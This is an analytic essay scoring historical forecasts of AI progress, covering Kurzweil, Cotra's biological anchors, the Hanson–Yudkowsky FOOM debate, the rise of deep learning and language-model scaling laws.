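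Many of the failures came from applying the exponential curve to subjects where it didn't fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. According to Luu, it actually grew by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide growth came from poorer countries catching up, which is weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people will live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, a delay of 18 years in 15 years.

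None of the futurists on Luu's list did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business forecaster Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu found that the futurists tended to apply a few big ideas to every subject, knew little about the subjects themselves, and did not seriously review their past errors. Luu contrasted them with people who had better records, who knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. Microsoft's early leaders were vague about dates but strikingly accurate about the general direction of the future.

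Luu chose the second group from memory, which favours people already famous for being right. The percentages also aren't adjusted for how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% largely by betting against other people's extreme predictions, so a perfect record may reflect caution more than foresight. Kurzweil's 1998 date for a computer chess champion was only a year too late. He based it on a measured series of ratings in a narrow field, so it fits Luu's conclusion better than his forecasts about medicine do.

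### The biological anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated how much computing power it takes to run a mind. In a 169-page report in 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much computation it would take to train one, and when somebody could afford it. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Because she based most of her estimates on training neural networks, her forecast was partly an extrapolation of the current paradigm.

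She called her reference points biological anchors. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and then the most advanced, had taken about 10²³ operations, so this anchor implied that computers were already nearly powerful enough. But neural networks usually need far more examples than people do.

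Other anchors allowed for this by imagining a network about as large as the brain and estimating how many examples it would need. The total also depends on the horizon, which is how long the network has to act before it finds out whether it did well. As an illustration, take a network that uses 10¹⁵ operations for each second of activity and needs 10¹³ examples:

- with a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹⁵ × 10¹³ × 1 = 10²⁸ operations
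- with a horizon of one hour, it takes 3,600 times as many, about 4 × 10³¹

Another anchor used the amount of information in the human genome. The highest anchor used all the computation done by animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* describes how some readers treated this figure as an upper limit. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them.

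Cotra then projected how fast AI developers' computing would grow, through higher spending and cheaper hardware, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. Her main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She assumed that the computation needed for transformative AI would halve more slowly, every two to three years, because researchers could not practise directly on a task that machines could not yet do. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

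Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result: a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that all these forecasts make the same mistake. He divided the problem into three quantities. Forecasters can graph the first, the computing power available. The second, researchers' knowledge of how to build AI, is hard to graph. Almost nothing is known about the third, the computing power researchers need at each level of knowledge. In his view, an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't help, because a machine may use computation very differently. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

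Yudkowsky's essay is written as a dialogue in which an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the model already accounts for improvements in algorithms, and that its wide range of anchors allows for uncertainty. Against the first reply, he argued that if algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, someone using only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power, which he found absurd. The history of Go supports him, since AlphaGo depended on ways of training deep networks that researchers had barely begun to develop in 2006. Against the second, he said that combining several irrelevant estimates still gives an irrelevant answer.

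A third reply in the dialogue, which is harder to dismiss, is that even a poor estimate of the brain's computing power might set rough limits. Human-level AI would be unlikely on a computer a million times less powerful than the brain and likely on one a million times more powerful. Yudkowsky objected that with limits so far apart, a forecast could easily be right by coincidence. His objection holds for forecasts of a precise date, but even very wide limits rule out some forecasts, such as Simon's for 1980.

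Yudkowsky's argument also implied that the 2050s were too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers with thirty years to look for a method that needed less computing power would probably find one. He gave no date of his own in the essay, but he acknowledged that a forecast he made as a teenager had failed. In 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability.

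### How the anchors look in 2026

Cotra's horizon shrank from about thirty years to well under ten in less than six years, so her forecasts did not follow the old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. In 2022 she put her median for transformative AI at about 2040, partly because she now thought AI would only have to automate AI research, which would then speed up everything else. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a discussion with two other forecasters, her median was 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. By February 2026, in the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she expected AI to be better than the top human experts at any remote task in the early 2030s. These milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

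In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and 5% that it would outdo the top experts in every field. In her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she estimated that AI was reaching smaller milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January. She didn't think this alone justified raising either probability by a similar amount.

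Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) traces Cotra's error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She was close on spending and the price of hardware, but she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and those for the most advanced models became about three times as efficient. Her estimate was based on progress in matching AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target with little room left for improvement, and efficiency rises faster on harder tasks. With smaller errors in the same direction, effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

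As with Moravec's table, errors about the pace of growth change the forecast more than errors about the brain. If transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective computing power of 2020, and that power grows 3.6-fold a year, developers will reach the requirement in 12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years. With 10.7-fold growth, they will reach it in about 12. Moving from a one-second to a one-hour horizon multiplies the requirement by 3,600 but adds only three and a half years at the faster pace.

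Crox had made a similar correction to a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Faster growth in computing and algorithms moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption and some allowance for slower growth later brought the average forecast to 2030. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, so it is much weaker evidence than the growth rates.

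Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was largely sound and that one wrong number made the forecast date wrong. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten objected that when Cotra shortened her forecast in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Alexander's argument also risks being circular. He counts it in the model's favour that the corrected version gives about 2030, because many people now expect that date, but they may be wrong too.

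*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is nearly right, because the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two usually give an answer within a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the accuracy of the others can't correct the answer. The essay also argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind has already happened. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from letting the model work for longer before answering. A commenter replied that the longer working time gave about two years of progress almost free, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

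Alexander's judgment seems fair so far. Yudkowsky was probably right that the 2050s were too late, and he had said that if AI arrived as early as 2025, it might come by a route researchers already knew. But most of the unexpected speed came from improving and enlarging neural networks, and the new paradigm he expected on a longer timescale has not appeared. Forecasters have also come to rely less on comparisons with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), which moves its dates for automated programming slightly earlier, estimates the computing power required from the length of tasks AI can complete.

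### The scores

For Moravec and Kurzweil, the table separates forecasts of hardware from forecasts of general AI. It also includes one of Kurzweil's predictions about medicine.

| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI in about 2010 | Trend extrapolation | More than 16 years | No: the hardware was not enough | Moderate |
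| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Trend extrapolation | About zero | Yes | Good |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: self-improving AI in 2020 | Jump argument | More than 6 years | Not yet tested | Moderate |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for $1,000 in 2023 | Trend extrapolation | More than 3 years | No: growth did not speed up | Good |
| Kurzweil, 2001: life expectancy rising by over a year each year by 2011 | Trend extrapolation | More than 15 years | No | Good |
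| Kurzweil: human-level AI in 2029 | Trend extrapolation | Open | Open | Moderate |
| Cotra, 2020: 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Trend and paradigm extrapolation | Open | So far yes on neural networks, no on the pace of algorithms | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: sooner than the 2050s, by a new route if it takes decades | New-paradigm argument | No date | Open | Poor |

At the present rate of improvement, $1,000 will not buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ standard operations a second before about 2035. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, he will have been right about the date even though the computing power he thought it required still costs more than $1,000.

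Of these forecasts, only Cotra's came with a full set of probabilities. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, the first date at which her forecast can be tested. Her Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.81 if it has arrived by then and 0.01 if it hasn't.

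## The rise of deep learning and the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Cotra could base her 2020 forecast on neural networks because most AI research by then used them. Few people expected this in 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about how AI would advance. Neither predicted deep learning, but its success helps test the claims both made about hardware, knowledge and insight.

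### Why neural networks took over

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a convolutional network, meaning that it applied the same small detectors at every position in a picture. A detector that has learned to respond to an edge in one corner will respond to edges everywhere, so the network has much less to learn. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a network of this kind by 1980, and Yann LeCun trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet learned by the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described in 1986, and Hinton was on the AlexNet team.

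The data and the hardware had changed more than the method. ImageNet supplied about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training. The team trained the network, which had 60 million adjustable numbers, in about a week on two graphics processors, chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The team also used some newer techniques, such as switching off random units during training so that the network relied less on any one of them. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the graphics processors mattered more than any particular algorithm.

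AlexNet therefore brought a new paradigm to image recognition, where most rival programs relied on hand-designed features, but it was also an old method with more computing power. In 2008, someone who said the leading methods would fail and someone who said an old idea needed faster computers could both have been right.

AlexNet fell short of a ten-year discontinuity in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but with only two earlier contests for comparison, the test could hardly have come out differently. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. At that pace, even a perfect program in 2012 would have delivered 25.8 / 2.4 ≈ 10.8 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 9.8 years. On a logarithmic scale, a ten-year discontinuity would have required an error rate below 10%, which the contest's winners reached only in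 2014. The finding therefore rules out very little. (AI Impacts found discontinuities of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 technological trends it examined, but it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.)

### Gradual growth or a sudden local rise

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008, a transcript of a live debate in 2011 and some later summaries. Page numbers below refer to this book.

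Hanson argued from the history of growth. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves quickly together. But he thought at most three such bursts had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate (pp. 3–4). He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better ones, and finally bursts out to dominate most industries.

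The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community (p. 10). He later compared minds to cities, which work well because people got many details right, and wrote that both "best improve gradually" (p. 233).

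Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (p. 235), which he called FOOM. He meant that one AI would leave everything else far behind within weeks or hours. He pictured a small team finding a few deep insights and writing a program smart enough to reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436). He estimated that about ten insights were missing (p. 445).

Yudkowsky gave recursion as the main reason. An AI that invents a better way to store memories can install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory (p. 240), whereas writing a chess program wouldn't change how it thinks. Farming and science made people more productive without rewiring their brains, so he thought the history of growth was a poor guide.

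He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction (pp. 238–239). If each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons on average, about 0.25% of the original number remains after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 the number grows 400-fold. A slight improvement in an AI could likewise turn a fading series of self-improvements into an accelerating one. The comparison shows how a smooth trend could produce a sudden jump, but it does not establish that AI research has such a threshold or where it would lie.

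In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel notes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week (p. 400), which means doubling about every two and a half hours. Garfinkel found the supporting arguments too weak for such an extreme claim. One was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte (p. 444), and another was that a small difference in brain design separates people from chimpanzees (p. 448). The chimpanzee comparison suggests that small changes to a mind can matter a great deal, but people also needed many thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to build an industrial economy, which fits Hanson's view at least as well.

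The usual contrast between Hanson as the extrapolator and Yudkowsky as the one who expected a break is too simple. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. He rejected the idea that one project would capture the growth, and he thought the first machine intelligences might be copies of human brains, which would have been a new paradigm. Yudkowsky argued for both a jump and a new paradigm. Garfinkel suspects that he still borrowed from the AI of the time, because he imagined people and then the AI itself improving a program by writing code, not by training it on data.

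### The disagreements one at a time

The 2023 reviewer on LessWrong selected claims for which there was by then some evidence, and asked whether the fifteen years after the debate would have surprised Hanson's readers or Yudkowsky's readers more.

Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by hand-coding knowledge, and praised its knowledge base as one of "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" (p. 227). Yudkowsky called it "almost entirely" fake knowledge (p. 228). He proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random label to test what it could still do. Hanson replied that replacing all of Yudkowsky's words would also destroy his ability to converse, although he obviously knew things (p. 229). By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format (p. 497).

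Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, as the reviewer says. Hanson had predicted that programs able to use Cyc's knowledge would arrive well before programs able to use "random human writings", but language models learned from such writings. Hanson's reply about the random labels has held up better than his opinion of Cyc. A language model receives words as arbitrary numbers and still learns a lot from how people combine them.

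A brain emulation is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs on a computer. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to come first (p. 26), while Yudkowsky expected AI first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain uploading. This modestly favours Yudkowsky. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, for example, AI coming first would favour Yudkowsky by less than two to one. Both men were also very unsure of the date. Yudkowsky wrote, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" (p. 682).

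If AI projects can easily use each other's work, one project is less likely to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky expected little sharing because he saw a different design in every laboratory. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language" (p. 278). He also expected that improvements in one AI's algorithms would not spread to others. Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always begin in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then converge (p. 339).

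The reviewer gives both points to Hanson. Most leading systems now use a single network design, the transformer, and improvements to it help with speech, pictures and text. Engineers also attach image networks to language models, and can merge two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters objected that averaging works only if the networks began their training together, and that companies mostly train new models from scratch. Hanson clearly won on algorithms, which spread fast, but the record on learned knowledge is more mixed.

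**Computing power against algorithms.** Yudkowsky's "rough estimate" was that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps a 1996 one (p. 257). He expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" in an intelligence explosion (p. 627). Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously" (p. 497), which describes AlexNet well, a year before it appeared. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. The reviewer thinks this growth would have astonished anyone who had believed Yudkowsky.

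One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer if given modern chips, but would have got far on their existing computers if given modern papers. The papers would surely have saved them years, but they still couldn't have trained anything close to GPT-3, so the example doesn't support the claim that little hardware is enough. Yudkowsky himself later attributed the heavy use of computing to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right, and his estimate was for running a mind, which takes far less computing than training one. But a claim about what ideal researchers could do doesn't help much in forecasting actual progress.

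Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI would need human-made content. Hanson thought that people with better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people who had inherited a civilisation (p. 449). Yudkowsky thought a better design could make up for missing knowledge, as it had when humans overtook older species (p. 448). In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program without studying human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Hanson called it weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could advance quickly without much such content.

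The reviewer points out that DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started, and that language models are trained on a large share of everything people have written. The post wrongly says that OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 also needed human games, when it learned by playing against itself. The reviewer declined to name a winner. Up to 2023, the evidence from general systems favoured Hanson and the evidence from board games favoured Yudkowsky.

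### Who came out ahead

Of the five claims that the reviewer found easy to judge, Hanson won three and Yudkowsky two, so the reviewer puts Hanson slightly ahead. But two of Hanson's wins concern sharing, and the reviewer admits that one mirrors the other. If they are counted as one claim, the score is tied at two each.

Yudkowsky reads the record very differently. In a 2021 chat, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that reality had turned out to be "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer", because simple networks generalised more widely than even he had argued. But he also admitted he was surprised that systems were improving quickly through more computing power, without rewriting themselves, which counts against his 2008 scenario. He now found it more plausible that AI could spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

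It is hard to check how much of this Yudkowsky had said in advance. He recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars despite having no "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the book for "car" and "cortex" and didn't find the remark. The book does contain his claim that AI with human ability in a field such as biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the AI's breadth, not how simple it would be.

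In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky implied he was a good forecaster without publishing forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, Paul Christiano judged that Yudkowsky's overall view in 2008 had been better than Hanson's, especially in expecting general methods and rapid progress. But Christiano thought the scenario of nine people taking over the world looked even less likely than it had in 2008, since leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

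Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Another commenter, Zack Davis, later counted nearly 300 names in the credits for GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against small teams. Davis also made the more basic objection that deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" leaves too much room for interpretation to count as a forecasting record.

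Hanson's weakest forecast was about timing. In 2012 he asked AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the past twenty years, and extrapolated to a date at least a century away. Melanie Mitchell, who works on analogies, had answered 5%. At that pace, the remaining 95% would take 380 years. In 2022, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in her field, and it got nine right. In *robin hanson ai x risk debate highlights and analysis*, a debating opponent reports that Hanson still thinks human-level AI could take another hundred years.

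The main question remains open, because nobody has yet seen what happens when an AI can redesign itself without human researchers. A small team with a modest computer now looks unlikely to build such an AI, but a very fast rise in capability inside one large company would still fit much of what Yudkowsky argued. A rise shared by several companies would fit Hanson's view better.

### Forecasts modelled on the AI of the day

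Other forecasters made the simpler mistake of assuming that future AI would do the same kinds of task as current AI, only better. Erdil (2025) traces this mistake through several waves of AI in *What AI can currently do is not the story*.

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that a computer's abilities depend on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". Deep learning soon made this wrong, since nobody writes or fully understands the rules inside a large network. They also argued that machine learning was making it possible to automate non-routine work, so their paper was less old-fashioned than the quotation suggests. But they expected creative work to be among the hardest to automate, and ten years later language models and image generators were producing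 verse and illustrations on request.

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This description fit the systems of the time, which learned from labelled examples to predict things like whether a borrower would repay. Erdil counts the view as another failed extrapolation, overturned by generative AI. That is a little harsh, since a language model does literally work by predicting the next piece of text. But thinking of AI as a supplier of predictions gave readers little reason to expect programs that write essays and software.

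Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Baidu and Google, published a table in 2016 of what AI could do. It included tagging faces in photographs, approving loans, transcribing speech and translating sentences. Erdil notes that it left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which seemed to be among AI's most important abilities by 2025. Ng's table described the present, so these omissions are not failed forecasts. But he also offered a rule of thumb for the near future, that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. The rule was useful for finding products to build in 2016, but it was wrong as a limit on AI by 2020, when GPT-3 could write passable articles.

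Erdil sees the same pattern in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

- language models can affect 20% of tasks, and automation pays for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks
- automation saves 30% of labour costs, and labour is about half of all costs, so those tasks become 15% cheaper
- a 15% lower cost means 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18 times the productivity, and 4.6% × 0.18 ≈ 0.8%

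Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better language models, but expects AI to learn tasks it cannot yet do at all. The ten years have not passed, so the forecast cannot be judged yet.

Erdil concludes from these cases that past trends are a good guide to tasks AI can already do a little, but a poor guide to tasks it cannot do at all. For the latter, he prefers to reason from the brain's computing power and the available data. The record in chess and Go supports his first claim. The second relies on a few failures that he chose himself, and earlier forecasts based on the brain also had large errors.

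### Who expected deep learning to work

A few people did back deep networks before 2012. In 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov wrote that researchers had known since the 1980s that, to compress data well, deep networks needed fast computers, large data sets and good starting values for the connections. They said all three were now available. Their claim covered only one use of networks, but they identified the right obstacles. They were a few years early about computers and data, and the special starting values turned out to matter less than they thought, since AlexNet began from random ones.

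LeCun and Yoshua Bengio made a fuller new-paradigm argument in 2007. Kernel methods, which were popular at the time, classified a new picture largely by its similarity to training pictures. If an object can appear in ten positions, ten sizes and ten kinds of light, a method that relies on similarity may need examples of all 1,000 combinations, whereas a deep network might learn about position, size and light separately. LeCun and Bengio concluded that kernel methods could not scale up to the tasks that AI requires and that deep networks might. They gave no date, but they were right about both methods.

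At the end of 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg repeated on his blog a forecast of human-level AI, with 2025 as the single most likely year and 2028 as the mean. He also expected a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, within eight years. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022. It could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound. If Gato counts, Legg's forecast for such a system was three years too early.

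Hassabis's forecasts are harder to score. Yudkowsky credits him with a bold and correct prediction that deep learning would work, but in a 2010 talk Hassabis argued more generally that AI researchers should borrow ideas from how the brain's systems work, without copying every neuron. He has since recalled that DeepMind's founders expected to need about twenty years, which would mean 2030, but his recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast printed at the time would be.

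These people knew the method well and had staked their careers on it. Lenat had likewise staked his career on Cyc and was just as confident, and neural network researchers had already been hopeful for two decades when Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote. Commitment to a method therefore didn't show whether it would work. LeCun and Bengio offered a better guide by giving a specific reason why the leading method would need too many examples.

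### The scores

| Forecast | Style | Timing error | Was the mechanism right? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006: conditions for deep networks now met | New-paradigm argument | About 6 years, if AlexNet is the test | Mostly | Moderate |
| LeCun and Bengio, 2007: AI needs deep networks, not kernel methods | New-paradigm argument | No date | Yes | Moderate |
| Hanson, 2008: Cyc's hand-written knowledge is promising | Paradigm extrapolation | No date | No | Moderate |
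| Hanson, 2008: emulations slightly likelier to come first | New-paradigm argument | No date | Probably not | Good |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: about ten insights and little computing will do | New-paradigm argument | No date | Not so far | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one AI leaves the rest behind within weeks | Jump argument | No date | Not yet tested | Moderate |
| Hanson, 2011: success comes from old methods on cheaper hardware | Trend and paradigm extrapolation | No date | Largely | Moderate |
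| Legg, 2011: a general learned system by the end of 2019 | New-paradigm argument | 3 years, if Gato counts | Yes | Moderate |
| Hanson, 2012: human-level AI at least a century away | Trend extrapolation | Open | Doubtful, since progress sped up | Moderate |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013: creative work resists automation | Paradigm extrapolation | No date | No | Poor |
| Ng, 2016: tasks of under a second, if read as a limit | Paradigm extrapolation | No date | No | Moderate |
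| Acemoglu, 2024: 0.7% more output in ten years | Paradigm extrapolation | Open | Open | Good |

Hardly any of these forecasts included both a date and a probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated yet. LeCun and Bengio did best at predicting the method. Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about the importance of hardware but less accurate about Cyc. Hanson's century-long forecast shows that extrapolating from an expert's impression of progress can fail badly.

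## Whether larger language models would stall

By 2019 few researchers doubted that deep learning worked, and forecasters began to argue about whether language models would keep gaining abilities as they grew. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion. Some people expected that making models larger, with much the same method, would lead to human-level AI. Others expected progress to stall and named tasks they thought larger models would still fail.

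### What a scaling law forecasts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation. With enough data and a well-chosen model size,

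L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the computation used in training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. The curve held while computation grew a hundred-million-fold, though Kaplan's team expected it to flatten eventually.

Kaplan's team also calculated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several companies followed this advice and built very large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that the advice was wrong. After training over 400 models at DeepMind, Hoffmann's team concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. Kaplan's team had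 reached a different answer partly because it used the same schedule in every run for shrinking the adjustments made to the model during training, which distorted the results of shorter runs. To test their own rule, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and beat it by more than seven points on a broad set of exam questions.

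Hoffmann's formula also has a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants were off, because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results. Their own fit to the same data was

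L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

It supports equal growth, and it shows what ten times the computation would have bought for Chinchilla:

- Chinchilla as built: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739
- with 3.16 times the parameters and tokens: 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

The loss falls by 2.7%, compared with 11% in Kaplan's formula, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. But the part above the floor shrinks by a third. The probability the model typically gives the right next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

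These formulas don't predict whether the better model can add, translate or plan. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had to start its projections for larger models from GPT-3's scores on separate tests, because those scores couldn't be calculated from the scaling laws. A scaling law is a trend extrapolation about loss, so anyone who used one to forecast human-level AI was also making a paradigm extrapolation.

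### The case for larger models

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for example, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Building in knowledge helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and the hand-built parts make it harder to use the extra computation.

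Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He did not mention language models, and in a 2025 interview he argued that they were the wrong path to intelligence because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience. His forecast could therefore come true even if language models stalled.

The essayist Gwern Branwen made the more specific claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3 appeared. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger versions and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen's reason was that predicting text gets harder as a model improves. The model first learns spelling and common words, and later needs grammar, facts and reasoning to remove the remaining errors. For example, a model might write "Janelle ate some ice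 cream, because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but eliminating such mistakes would lower the model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. The last small reductions in average error might therefore require most of what people call understanding.

Branwen admitted that this had long felt like a magic trick. A model might need more text than exists, or spend its capacity on memorising facts. GPT-3 was persuasive because its loss followed the predicted curve and it could also learn new tasks from a few examples, which the curve had not predicted. But Branwen overstated the drop in loss, writing that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's, from 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and the 1.73 uses natural ones. In the same units, the loss fell by about 25%, from about 2.3 to 1.73.

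Branwen wrote "I don't know" about what a model with a thousand times more computation would learn, and knew of nobody who did. A follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), was easier to score. Branwen correctly expected video generation to follow image generation, and expected developers to stop adding parameters to ordinary dense models, since Chinchilla had shown that such models needed more data. Branwen also thought the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, but ChatGPT's success later that year pushed them into doing so.

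### The failures that Marcus and LeCun named

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020). Given a prompt in which someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, the model gave the total as five. It also got wrong where a person had left some keys, and predicted that someone who drank a bottle of hydrochloric acid would get sick of it. Marcus concluded that it was time to invest in different approaches. A month later, his *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed one such approach, a hybrid of learning and explicit reasoning with a large store of knowledge.

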